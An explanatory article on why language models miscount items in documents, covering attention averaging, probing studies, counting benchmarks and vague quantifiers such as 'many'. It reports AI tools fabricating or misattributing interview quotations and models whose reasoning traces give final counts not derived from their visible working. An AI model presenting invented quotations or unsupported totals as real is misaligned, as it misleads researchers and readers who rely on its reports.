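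The human figure probably overstates fabrication. Only those 15 of one study's 54 interviews had been released, so any quotation from the other 39 counted as fabricated. Jowsey and colleagues acknowledge this. They also could not find some of a second article's quotations in its data, which were complete, and neither research team replied to their emails.

Copilot's quotations came mostly from the first two or three pages, although some datasets were more than 150 pages long. It never gave the requested participant numbers. If it had taken them from the same few pages, it would have missed nearly all the participants. The pattern fits Microsoft's warning that Copilot may read only the beginning of a document.

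The study tested one product with one prompt, more than two years ago, and current models very likely invent fewer quotations. But users of other tools have similar complaints. In Nesta's *Six reasons why human-led qualitative research is safe from AI… for now*, two researchers at the British innovation foundation describe trying NotebookLM on interviews about heat pumps. They had already coded many of the interviews by hand, so they could recognise mistakes. NotebookLM credited quotations to the wrong participant and gave some that weren't in the transcripts. It also presented one person's comment as a theme, and double-counted themes by treating different words for the same feeling as separate patterns. Nesta doesn't report how often these errors occurred, so the account shows only that they happen in ordinary use.

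### What citations catch

Many tools now attach a citation to each claim, and users can ask for one. OpenAI's advice for ChatGPT Enterprise includes a prompt that requests the section number and exact text behind every answer. Invented items are then easy to catch if someone searches the document for a few words of the quotation. The same search usually exposes a wrong attribution. The link alone isn't enough, since NotebookLM's links sometimes led to the wrong transcript.

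Citations are much less help with double counting. If a list includes the same person as both "Maria" and "participant 7", each entry may have a genuine quotation, and both will pass the check. Citations don't help with omissions at all, because a participant who isn't on the list has no citation to look up.

Checking citations can make the total less accurate, because it removes invented items but doesn't find missed ones. Suppose 12 participants complained about cost, and the model misses two of them and invents two others. Its total of 12 is correct by luck. A researcher who looks up every quotation then deletes the two invented entries and reports 10, which is 17% too low.

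Experiments suggest that a second model would be much worse at finding missed items than at spotting added ones. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a poem and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were gone. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's items that are correct) with recall (the share of the true items that it found). Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 73%, Llama 4 Maverick 33% and GPT-4.1-mini 30%. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead, all three scored nearly 99.5%. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores on the removal task by about 36% on average, so models seem to miss removed lines because nothing in the text marks where they were.

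Those models are old, and newer ones would presumably be better at comparing two poems. Checking a count is harder, though, because there is no complete list to compare it with. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They made 500 flawed copies of notes from medical consultations. In 298, they removed one fact that the consultation transcript established, and in the other 202 they added or altered something. Models then scored the notes against the transcripts.

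Across eight versions of the check, the model scored a note with an added or altered fact below the intact version 79% to 94% of the time. It scored a note with a missing fact below the intact version 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. Rewording the instructions and taking a vote among several answers didn't produce a usable check.

Fox and colleagues improved detection by having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note. The best version wrongly flagged 6.2% of the intact notes and correctly flagged 36.9% of those with an omission, so it still missed almost two thirds of them.

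In the listing step, models extracted 646 of 650 facts from 27 consultations that the team had written and whose contents were therefore known. This count leaves out three attempts that failed a quality check. So a model can find nearly everything in one short text when its task is to list the contents. This supports asking for a separate list from each interview, but it is little evidence that a list drawn from all thirty at once would be reliable.

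People don't seem to share the models' weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physicians reviewing such notes caught omissions about as often as objective errors. So to find missing items, someone has to read at least some of the documents in full and compare them with the list, which takes far longer than looking up a dozen quotations.

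## Why transformers lose the exact total

A model can find every item, judge each one correctly and still give the wrong total. In Oolong, most of GPT-5's decline on long inputs remained even when the researchers printed the correct label next to every text. Part of the cause is that transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, combine information from many places by averaging, and an average does not show how many items went into it. Transformers also have no component that adds one for each item.

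### Attention as a weighted average

A transformer represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open-weight model, uses vectors of 4,096 numbers and passes them through 36 layers. In each layer, attention mixes information from other tokens into each vector, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each vector separately. The model predicts its next token from the vector at the last position, so that one vector has to contain the total before the model can write it.

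Attention works like this:

1. For the token it is updating, the model computes a score s_j for every token j that it can draw on.
2. It converts the scores into weights, w_j = e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_i). The weights are all positive and add up to 1.
3. It multiplies each token's vector v_j by its weight and adds up the results: Σ w_j v_j.

Because the attention weights add up to 1, the result is a weighted average. A class of 10 children and a class of 30 can have the same average age, so nobody can work out the size of a class from its average age.

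Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, apply this to the strings "10" and "1100". Suppose the model has no information about positions and every token can draw on every other. Each one gets the score a and each zero gets the score b. In a string with n₁ ones and n₀ zeros, the ones together receive this share of the weight:

n₁e^a / (n₁e^a + n₀e^b)

Dividing the top and bottom by n₀ leaves an expression that depends only on the ratio n₁/n₀. That ratio is 1 for both strings, so attention produces the same average for both. The MLP and every later layer then receive the same input and give the same output for both. The model therefore has to give the same answer when asked how many ones each string contains, although the correct answers are 1 and 2.

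In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) make the same argument about any text followed by a copy of itself. They also point out that proportions don't have this problem. Such a model could still work out what share of the reviews is positive, but not how many there are.

The proof doesn't apply directly to real transformers, because they have information about positions and each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. Even one distinctive token is enough to get around the proof. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with a marker added to the end of the text, a transformer with no position information can test any condition built from polynomial inequalities between token counts, such as whether a text contains more a's than b's.

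The marker helps because each string has exactly one. With equal weights, it makes up a third of the average for "10" and a fifth of the average for "1100", so the two strings no longer have the same average. Theory therefore doesn't rule out counting, but it is difficult because the model represents the count as a fraction, and these fractions get very close together as strings get longer.

### How the gaps shrink

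Suppose a text has k identical items and one marker, all with equal weight. The marker's share of the average is 1/(k+1), and the model has to recover k from that share. The gap between the shares for k and k+1 items is

1/(k+1) − 1/(k+2) = 1/((k+1)(k+2))

| Items (k) | Marker's share | Gap to k+1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0909 | 0.0076 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.000001 |

With ten times as many items, the gap is roughly a hundred times smaller. Language models often run in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant digits. If a model stored the share as a single bf16 number, some neighbouring counts would round to the same value from about 180 items. Real models can spread a count over many numbers and do some steps at higher precision, so 180 isn't a prediction for any of them, but the gaps shrink in the same way.

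Barbero and colleagues prove a more general version. They compare a text with a copy that has its last token repeated, and show that if the position information fades with distance, the final vectors of the two become arbitrarily similar as the text grows. In Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google, the difference between the final vectors for two strings of ones was close to the limit of machine precision at a length of about 50. The difference shrank more slowly when the digits varied.

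Turning the fraction back into a whole number also takes a lot of computation. Yehudai and colleagues describe a transformer that gives weight only to tokens matching the one being counted. If there are c of them, each gets a weight of 1/c, and the MLP has to convert 1/c into c. They prove that an MLP precise enough to tell apart all counts up to n must grow in proportion to n. A trained model's MLPs have a fixed size, so it can't use this method on arbitrarily long texts.

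Their other method avoids the conversion by keeping a separate tally for every token in the vocabulary. This works if the vector has at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens. If it has fewer, part of one token's count gets added to another's. When the vocabulary is at least twice the size of the vector, some texts of n tokens produce an error at least on the order of √n. Qwen3-8B has about 152,000 tokens in its vocabulary and only 4,096 numbers per vector.

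A deeper network could in principle separate the overlapping tallies, but Yehudai and colleagues prove that finding the most frequent token then requires larger weights as the vocabulary grows. They argue that this makes exact counting unstable and very hard to learn. They trained small transformers with vectors of 16, 32 and 64 numbers on vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens. As the vocabulary grew beyond the vector's length, the error rose until the models did no better than always guessing the average count. Longer vectors, more layers and more attention heads delayed the failure but did not prevent it.

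The vocabulary result probably matters less for documents than it first appears. A user who asks how many participants complained about cost wants a count of one kind of thing. If the early layers mark every such complaint in the same way, the later layers have only one kind of mark to count, however large the vocabulary is, but they would still have to recover the number from an average.

### Writing the count down

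People count long lists by keeping a running number and adding one for each item. Zhang, Cao and You explain in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) that a transformer can't do this internally for long, because information passes through a fixed number of layers before the model produces a token. A model with 36 layers can't update a running total 200 times in one pass through them.

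Step-by-step reasoning avoids this limit by putting the running total in the text, so the model doesn't have to recover a large count from an average. The model writes "participant 1, yes, 1 so far", and those words become part of its input. For the next participant, it only has to judge one interview and add one to the last number if the answer is yes. When the list ends, the last number is the total.

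Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini on strings of a's and b's, with every letter a separate token. The model counted the a's in 1,000 strings of each length. Reasoning step by step raised its accuracy from 51% to 97% on strings of 10 to 20 letters. On strings of 30 to 40, accuracy rose from 8% to only 56%, so a written counter helps but isn't reliable.

Models don't always keep a written running count unless told to. Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025), in *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open-weight models sequences of 10 to 100 letters or words. The models were most accurate when told to write numbers or other markers as they went. Without that instruction, none of them counted systematically, though the GPT and Gemini models still gave estimates fairly close to the true number.

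A written counter also depends on the model keeping its place in the text. Yehudai and colleagues had Gemma 2 count step by step and found that it still counted less accurately as the sequences grew. It lost track of its position and, in its working, wrote tokens that were not in the sequence.

### Counting identical items

Keeping one's place is hardest when all the items look the same. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested 205 models on such sequences. They showed each model a row of a's separated by commas and asked how many there were, starting with one a and increasing the length. The models had no tools, and only an exact match counted as correct.

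For each model, Dai and Fan calculated a counting capacity, which is roughly the longest sequence that the model usually counts correctly. They split the model's record of right and wrong answers at a length τ, with a success rate p₁ up to τ and p₂ beyond it. The capacity is the τ that makes the observed record most likely, provided that p₁ is above one half and p₂ is below it. They didn't use the first wrong answer as the limit because it was nearly always an isolated slip. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model counted some longer sequence correctly.

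The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. From the earliest to the latest models, the median rose by a factor of 1.6, while context windows grew about 80-fold. These are the results for ten of the stronger models:

| Model | Counting capacity | Model | Counting capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 | GPT-5.2 | 152 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 320 | o3 | 103 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 317 | GPT-5 | 101 |
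| GPT-5.4 | 208 | GPT-5.6-sol | 96 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 |

Repeat tests of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, so small differences in the table mean little. Results also depend on the format. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 in one test with commas between the letters, but only to 19 with section signs (§).

Many of the wrong answers were round numbers, whatever the true count. Barbero and colleagues had seen this in 2024 with Gemini 1.5, whose most common answer by far was 100. Dai and Fan also found that when Gemini 3.7 Flash counted beyond its capacity, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low, such as 197 for 297.

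When the model's total is off by 100, it has usually made the error before writing the answer. To check whether the model drops a digit when it writes the number, Dai and Fan asked for the answer in words, and then as separate digits. Errors of 100 remained common in both formats. When they asked only for the last digit, Gemini was right 233 times out of 240, on sequences of up to 479 items. Gemini reasons before answering, so it may have made the error in its reasoning.

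Reasoning made little difference. For 77 models that can run with reasoning on or off, the median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Half of the changes were between a loss of 3 items and a gain of 7. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. Sixteen models had reached the output limit, but quadrupling it raised the median change only from zero to one item.

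Dai and Fan also read 697 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer. In 434 of them, the final number couldn't be derived from the visible working. In 247, the model wrote out its own copy of the sequence, or a numbered list, and reported where that ended. Of these, 125 stopped at a round number and 96 ran past the true end, including one that went on to 1,000. Some correct answers also lacked real working. One model gave up its tally at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was right. Some companies release only a summary of the reasoning, so the traces may leave out steps.

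### Why documents are different

A model can count beyond these capacities in a document when the items have labels that mark its place, such as participant numbers for interviews or titles for papers. After writing "participant 14, yes, 6 so far", it can go straight to participant 15. The items in a row of a's are identical, so if a model writes "50 so far", nothing in the text shows which a was the fiftieth, and it would have to count from the beginning to find its place again.

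Dai and Fan tested this difference with tasks that have many steps but distinct items. In one task, the model followed a chain in which each word pointed to another. Claude Sonnet 5 counted about 90 identical letters but followed chains of about 300 links. GPT-5.6-terra had a counting capacity of 115 but carried out 320 steps of a simple set of rules with 97% accuracy.

They also had models track four objects through a series of swaps, with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the number of swaps a model could follow in 12 of 13 cases, by a median factor of 4.6. The corresponding factor for counting identical letters was 1.07. This fits Chen and colleagues' earlier finding that models with reasoning did much better at counting reviews and other distinct texts.

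But distinct items don't help much if the model answers immediately. Dai and Fan asked six open-weight models to count letters mixed with other letters, and allowed no reasoning. Accuracy fell to between 10% and 48%, even at counts the same models handled easily in a row of identical letters. A document is always such a mixture, since most of its text isn't what the user wants counted.

Models also rank differently on the two kinds of task. GPT-5.6-sol has less than half of GPT-5.4's counting capacity, yet it scored higher on Oolong in separate tests. Performance on rows of letters is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model to count interview participants.

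### Reading the count with a linear probe

A wrong total doesn't show whether the model ever had the right one. Researchers test this with linear probes, which estimate a quantity from the numbers inside the model. A linear probe is a formula

ŷ = w·h + b

where h is a vector from one layer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The researchers collect vectors for lists whose true length they know, choose w and b to fit those lengths, and test the formula on other lists. If ŷ, rounded to a whole number, usually equals the true count, the count is present in the vector in a simple form. The probe is separate from the model, so its success doesn't prove that the model uses the same information.

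Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven open-weight models how many items were in lists of 3 to 15. They required an immediate answer and always took the most probable token, so chance played no part in the errors. They then applied a probe to the last layer for 520 lists of common English words:

| Model | Correct answers | True count recoverable when the answer was wrong | Typical wrong answer |
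|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89% | 86% | too high |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 85% | a nearby even number |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 89% | a nearby even number |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 96% | too low |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 40% | 93% | a nearby even number |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39% | 90% | a nearby even number |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 95% | often 8, 9 or 11 |

A probe fitted to shuffled counts was right only about 7% of the time. A probe fitted to the number the model wrote recovered that number in 40% to 76% of the wrong answers. So in every model, a simple probe could recover the correct count more often than it could recover the wrong number the model wrote.

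In the main test, Qwen 2.5 32B counted all 20 ten-word lists correctly but only one of the 20 eleven-word lists, for which it tended to answer 12. Gemma 2 27B made the same kind of error, but the smaller Gemma 2 9B kept giving the same mid-sized number for the longer lists. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may make different errors.

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) found something similar in five smaller models. The main test was a list containing "apple" ten times. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B output 8, Llama 3.2 3B output 14, and two larger Qwen models output the correct count. Putting commas between the words corrected two of the three models that had failed. Probes recovered the count almost perfectly from most layers of the Llama models, including the layers where the wrong answer became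 dominant.

Venkatesh traced the wrong answers to particular MLPs about 85% to 93% of the way through the layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, the leading candidate changed from 12 to 8 at one such MLP. Switching it off changed the answer, so it was at least partly responsible. But 12 was also wrong, so the MLP did not simply replace a correct answer.

The probes in both studies might be measuring the text's length instead of the count, because each extra item in a list of common words also makes the text longer. Venkatesh's probes are especially vulnerable to this problem because each one used only 13 lists of repeated words. Dai and Fan's mixed sequences are a better test because the number of target letters and the total length varied separately. Probes could still recover both the count and the length, using almost unrelated directions in the vector.

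Researchers have found the same gap outside text. *RepProbe* (2026) reports that models counting repeated actions in videos held a readable count in the last layer but tended to answer with a few preferred numbers. In models that count objects in images, *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) found that a probe with a single numerical output was unreliable in the later layers. Probes that chose among the possible counts still worked there, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the count is missing.

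### Tokenization, diluted attention or failure at the output

Researchers disagree about the main cause of these errors. Some blame tokenization, which splits text into chunks called tokens. A model that receives "strawberry" as two or three tokens doesn't receive the separate letters, so it has to have learned how many r's each token contains. If this explanation is right, models should make more errors when the tokens don't match the things being counted.

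Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini counted letters more accurately when each letter had its own token. Using step-by-step reasoning, it counted the a's correctly in 46% of unbroken strings of 10 to 20 letters, compared with 97% when each letter had its own token. For strings of 30 to 40 letters, separate tokens raised accuracy from 2% to 56%.

Tokenization doesn't seem to cause errors in counting whole words. Ait Hou and colleagues included lists of random letters and digits, which took about four times as many tokens per item as common words. All seven models counted these lists 7 to 24 percentage points more accurately than the lists of common words. The random strings may have been easier to tell apart, but the extra tokens didn't make counting harder overall. Three models also failed on Venkatesh's lists, in which every word was one token. Tokenization is therefore unlikely to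 explain why a model miscounts funders or interview participants, which are much larger than a token.

Another explanation is that the model has the right count but fails to output it. If so, a probe should find the correct count inside the model even when its answer is wrong, the wrong answers should favour particular numbers, and changing how the model produces its answer should improve accuracy. Ait Hou and colleagues found all three. When they told Qwen 2.5 32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B to list the items before giving the number, accuracy on lists of 10 to 15 words rose to between 97% and 100%.

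*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) proposes that a model can encode a count but fail to turn it into the right digit. To choose a token, a model compares its final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. In Qwen3-8B, the direction that encodes the count was almost perpendicular to the stored vectors for the digits, so a change in the count hardly affected which digit the model chose. Retraining only the vectors for the digits 1 to 9 raised accuracy from 14% to 61% when the model had to choose one of those digits.

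When the model could write freely, however, the same repair gave 0% accuracy. Retraining a small part of the attention layers raised accuracy in free writing from 7% to about 96%. The 7% starting figure depends heavily on the prompt format, and ranged from 0.1% to 39% with other formats. Even so, the result suggests that part of the fault lies before the final step of choosing a token.

Other attempts at repair support this. Dai and Fan changed the count that their probe read from the last position, and the model's answer almost never changed, so the model wasn't using that count. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of one late MLP. This corrected 20% to 25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only about 5% in Gemma 2 27B, which made the same kind of error. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the change fixed 84 answers and broke 182. The models don't seem to share a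 single faulty part.

The last explanation is diluted attention. As a list grows, each item gets a smaller share of the attention weight and neighbouring counts become harder to tell apart, as in the calculation with 1/(k+1). If this explanation is correct, accuracy should fall steadily with length, in much the same way in every model, and the vectors should not contain the exact count.

Dilution explains errors on short lists poorly. It can't explain why Qwen is right at 10 items and wrong at 11, or why a probe can still recover the count. Venkatesh also measured how widely the models spread their attention over the ten words, and found nearly the same spread in the models that failed and those that succeeded.

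Dilution is more plausible on long lists, though not in its simplest form. If a model represented the count as 1/(k+1) with a constant amount of noise, the error in the recovered count would grow with the square of k. A list would then have to more than double in length for accuracy to fall from 80% to 20%. In Dai and Fan's tests, accuracy typically fell that far when the list grew by only about a tenth. This noise would also produce near misses rather than errors of exactly 100.

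However, the exact count fades on long lists. Dai and Fan probed six open-weight models on sequences beyond the models' counting capacity. In the earliest layer they examined, the probe's reading still rose with the true count, but at half the earlier rate or less. In the last layer, it fell as the true count rose. None of the layers they examined still gave the exact number, so repairing the output step alone would not recover it.

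## Words such as "many" and "several" in place of a number

Even a model that has found, judged and added up every item may leave the number out of its answer, as Copilot did in Jowsey and colleagues' study. It may instead use a vague quantifier, such as "many", "several" or "some", which gives only a rough idea of how common something was.

### What the words mean

Linguists treat a quantifier as a relation between two sets. In "all participants complained about cost", R is the set of participants and S is the set of people who complained about cost. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, give the standard definitions:

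- "All" is true if every member of R is in S.
- "Some" is true if at least one member of R is in S.
- "No" is true if no member of R is in S.
- "Most" is true if more than half of R is in S, or |R ∩ S| > ½|R|.

These truth conditions are fixed. With 40 participants, "all" is true at 40 complaints and false at 39, and "most" becomes true at 21.

"Many Rs are S" is true if the number of Rs that are S, or their share of all Rs, exceeds some threshold, but the word "many" doesn't set either threshold. Listeners infer it from a comparison class (the cases they compare this one with) and from their expectations. In *VAQUUM* (2025), Wong, Nouwen and Gatt point out that 20 people at a conference would be unremarkable, but 20 toddlers there might well be "many".

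"Some" literally means "at least one", so "some people complained" is true whether only a few people complained or everyone did. But readers usually take "some" to mean "not all".

### Twelve of forty

If 12 of 40 interview participants complained about cost, a writer could fairly describe them as "several" or "a minority". "Many" would also be fair if earlier studies of the same service found only one or two such complaints. But "many participants found it too expensive" and "a minority found it too expensive" would probably lead to different decisions about the price.

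Some researchers publish numerical definitions of these words, which work well within one study but can't be carried over to another. *Research recruitment and consent methods in a pandemic*, an interview study of COVID-19 patients, used "a few" for 1 to 4 participants, "some" for 5 to 8, "many" for 9 to 12 and "most" for 13 to 16, presumably the whole sample. In a study of 40 people, 12 participants would be "many" by number, but they are the same share as 4.8 of 16, which falls between "a few" and "some". The definitions also reserve "most" for at least 81% of the sample, although the standard meaning is only more than half.

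### How models use the words compared with people

In *Are LLMs Models of Distributional Semantics?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that language models are better at exact quantity words than at vague ones, even though they learn words from how people use them. The researchers recruited 400 people, dropped 38 who failed attention checks, and put the same questions to 15 models. A typical question was whether many balls were yellow when 234 out of 500 were. Other versions asked about "few", "more than half" and "less than half", with totals from 10 to 1,000. For each word or phrase, the researchers worked out the share at which answers switched between no and yes, then compared the models' thresholds with people's.

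They report that models were closer to people on the exact quantifiers than on the vague ones, in every group except small models without instruction training. As printed, their table of averages supports this only for the three GPT models, all of which are now old. For those models, the gap between models and people was about 7 percentage points for "more than half" and 16 for "many". The pattern is reversed for the instruction-trained open-weight models, with gaps of 31 points for "more than half" and 16 for "many", though the columns may be mislabelled.

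People required roughly the same share of the total for "many", whatever the total was, while many of the models accepted smaller shares as the total grew. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may tend to use a fixed number as their threshold. A model with a threshold of 50 would accept "many" for 50 of 100 reviews and also for 50 of 1,000. If models do this when they summarise, the share needed for "many" will be smaller in a large collection than in a small one.

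In *Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025) used pictures instead of supplying the figures in the question. They showed 240 people and five models images of 100 shapes, some black squares and the rest white circles, and asked whether "most", "many", "some" or "a few" of the objects were squares. They also asked for the approximate percentage of squares, so they could distinguish misjudging the picture from choosing an odd word. The study covered six languages, with 40 people in each.

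People's use of "most" peaked when they estimated the share of squares at 91% to 100%. For the two reasoning models, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, it peaked between 51% and 70%. The lack of an option such as "nearly all" must have raised people's figure, but the models had the same four words to choose from. GPT-4o used "most" across almost the whole range, even when it estimated the share at below 50%, which makes the word false.

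People and reasoning models also used "many" differently. In one comparison, the middle half of people's uses fell between 40% and 80%, and the middle half of the models' uses fell between 30% and 50%. Twelve of 40, or 30%, is at the bottom of the models' range and below the people's. A reader who sees "many" can therefore overestimate the share even when the model has estimated it well.

Asking the model whether its word was appropriate may not help. Wong and colleagues collected 20,300 ratings from 203 people, who judged how accurately statements such as "there are many apples in the image" described 1,089 photographs, each showing between 2 and 100 objects. People rated "some" as less accurate when there were more objects, but two of the five models tested rated it accurate at any number. The models' ratings were also unrelated to how likely the models were to write the same statements.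 The models were small, so stronger ones may be more consistent.

Eida and colleagues studied a task closer to summarising, in which the model has to work out the quantity from data. They gave four open-weight models 100 invented tables of 15 rows each and asked for 20 statements per table, using words such as "all", "some", "no" and "most". Each model then wrote code to check its own statements against the table:

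| Model | True according to the code | True according to human annotators (30 tables) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.3% | 75.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 87.3% | 92.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.8% | 96.5% |

The code was too strict, partly because some of it treated "most" as "all". The best model did well, but a clean table of 15 rows is much easier to summarise than 40 interviews.

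### Summaries checked against the reviews

Amazon began to summarise customer reviews with AI in August 2023. That December, Bloomberg compared dozens of these summaries with the reviews, and The Star's *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (2023) carried the results:

| Product | What the summary mentioned | Customers who complained | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board game | "some" had mixed opinions on ease of use | 4 | over 500 |
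| Tennis balls | some disliked the smell | 7 | over 4,300 |
| Mason jars | "some" reported rusting lids | 16 | over 3,000 |
| Backpack | nothing about cheap straps | over 900 | 21,315 |

Every "some" in the table is literally true, but the tennis-ball complaint came from fewer than 0.2% of the customers who left ratings, while the backpack summary omitted a complaint made by more than 4% of that product's raters. Many ratings come without a written review, so the shares among written reviews would be higher. Bloomberg presumably picked striking cases. Even so, they show that readers can tell little about how common a complaint was from its appearance in a summary.

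Amazon's summaries exaggerated rare complaints, but models can also make the opposite error. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions on ten public questions and had 18 models summarise them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. Readers therefore can't correct for the error by always assuming that "some" means fewer people than it suggests, or by always assuming that it means more.

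Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, attribute poor summaries of disagreement to the way models combine opinions while they write. They first calculated the balance of opinion in film reviews on aspects such as plot and pacing, then had models describe only that result. Weaker models then reflected disagreement about as well as stronger ones. When the models had to combine the reviews themselves, some strong ones, including GPT-5, did reasonably well, but quality fell sharply in others.

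People writing summaries don't necessarily pick the most common opinions either. Malon (2023), in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, asked crowdworkers whether sentences from human-written summaries followed from individual Amazon reviews. They said yes for 627 of 1,920 sentence-review pairs, about a third. Malon then scored summaries by the average share of reviews that supported each sentence, giving no credit for repetition or for trivial statements such as "it is a shoe". Human summaries scored 22% to 24%, and sentences drawn at random from the reviews scored 18% to 19%. A program designed to choose widely shared opinions scored 47%. Each product had only eight reviews, so the writers could easily have reread them all.

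### Why models write "many"

One likely reason is that people write this way, and models learn from their text. *Learning Opinion Summarizers by Selecting Informative Reviews* (2021) offers some direct evidence. The human-written summaries used to train its model sometimes contained phrases such as "some users" and "a few customers", which the model had trouble producing accurately. The researchers think the relevant reviews were hard to find during training, so the model learned to predict such phrases from the preceding words of the summary rather than from the reviews. That system was small and specialised, while current chat models are trained on far more text of this kind. Whether they pick up the habit in the same way is conjecture.

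A vague word is also harder to mark wrong. If the true number is 12, "17" is an error, but "several" will pass almost any check. Malon describes earlier evaluations of summaries that were just as lenient. They counted a statement as fully faithful if a single review supported it, so "customers complained about rust" would pass even if only one customer had. Malon's stricter score still favours generic statements, because many reviews support them. *Hierarchical Indexing for Retrieval-Augmented Opinion Summarization* (2024) corrects for this by subtracting half of a summary's "genericness" from its prevalence score. Training would plausibly favour vague wording too if the people or programs that grade answers were equally lenient, but the evidence is about how researchers score summaries, not how companies train chat models.

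The model may also have no reliable total to state. On long lists, its internal vectors gradually lose the exact count, so "many" could be the most accurate word it can write. But a model without a reliable total may still state one, as ChatGPT did with Bernstein and colleagues' list of journals.

Some researchers have linked models' poor use of quantifiers to poor counting. *Vague quantification and object representation in humans vs. Large Vision Language Models* (2025), a talk by Montero's team, questions whether counting is the whole explanation, since people seem to rely on an approximate sense of number for these words rather than counting. The later results for o4-mini support this doubt, because the model estimated the percentages fairly well but still used the words differently from people.

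To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could give a model a document along with the correct total, ask for a summary, and check whether the summary still used "many". If it did, a missing total couldn't be the reason.

### Whether to count themes at all

Vague words are sometimes acceptable. Qualitative researchers, who study interviews and similar material to learn how people think and why, have long disagreed about whether to report numbers. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research*, a guide for reviewers and authors, lists "qualitative results need numbers" among ten common misperceptions. It warns that a low count can overshadow an important insight, and that counting can distance the researcher from what participants meant. If one patient in 40 describes a dangerous mix-up of medicines, the hospital needs to know about it, but reporting it as "1 of 40"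 makes it easy to dismiss.

Counting also requires interviews to be more structured. In an open conversation, the interviewer may raise cost with some participants and not with others. "12 of 40 mentioned cost" is then true of the transcripts, but it doesn't show that the other 28 were happy with the price. Writing "30%" would be more misleading, because a percentage looks like a survey result.

The guide accepts that researchers sometimes have good reasons to count. *On quantitizing revisited* argues for "quantitizing", or turning qualitative material into numbers, mainly because numbers can reveal patterns that are hard to see by reading alone. Leaving out counts also makes work for later researchers. For *Quantitizing findings from qualitative studies for integration in mixed methods reviewing*, reviewers had to collect phrases such as "many women" and "the majority of the women" from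 published studies and rank them to convert them to numbers. The original researchers could presumably have supplied the counts.

Even careful human counts depend on how people group the material. *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery* (Shi and Cocarascu, 2026) re-examined a standard collection in which annotators had matched arguments to key points to measure how common each point was. New annotators agreed with only 68% of the matches. They also found that, on one topic, about two thirds of the arguments labelled as fitting no key point did fit one. Each key point had only one new annotator, so some of the disagreement may come from individual judgement. Even so, an exact figure such as 17 based on such matches would look far more certain than it was.

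"Several" can therefore mislead less than a wrong "17". If the true number is 12 of 40, a reader who trusts the 17 will calculate 43% instead of 30%, and may repeat the wrong figure elsewhere. But this holds only if "several" reflects a judgement about the evidence, as it does when a researcher has read every transcript. A model may write "several" without having counted, and the word gives the reader less to check than "17" would.

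### When a reader needs the number

A vague word is enough when the reader only wants to know whether a theme exists and what people said about it, but readers need an exact number if they will compare it, calculate with it or act on a threshold. If 12 of 40 patients at one clinic and 20 of 40 at another complained about waiting times, a model could write "many" for both and hide the difference. A systematic review has to state exactly how many studies it included, and a company that recalls a product after ten reports of injury can't tell from "several" whether it has reached ten.

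In those cases the answer should also include the total and what was counted, as in "12 of the 40 participants mentioned cost without being asked". If the count is uncertain, a range such as "between 10 and 15 of the 40" is more useful than "many" or an unchecked precise figure, provided the range comes from an actual count.

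## What specific prompts and low temperature change

The usual advice for getting a correct count is to ask a more precise question and set the model's temperature to zero. A precise question prevents errors caused by an unclear request, and a low temperature reduces variation between runs by making the model's choice of tokens less random. But the model can still miss items, misjudge them or add them up wrongly.

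### From "how common" to a full counting prompt

Take the 30 interviews again, in which 12 participants complained about cost. A user might start with this:

> How common is this theme?

"Several participants raised it" is a reasonable answer, because the question doesn't ask for a number. The next version does:

> How many interviews mention it?

The model will now probably give a number, but the user hasn't said what counts as a mention. A participant who called the price fair has mentioned cost, and so has an interviewer who asked about it. Both 12 and 19 could be correct answers, depending on the rule. A third version supplies the rule:

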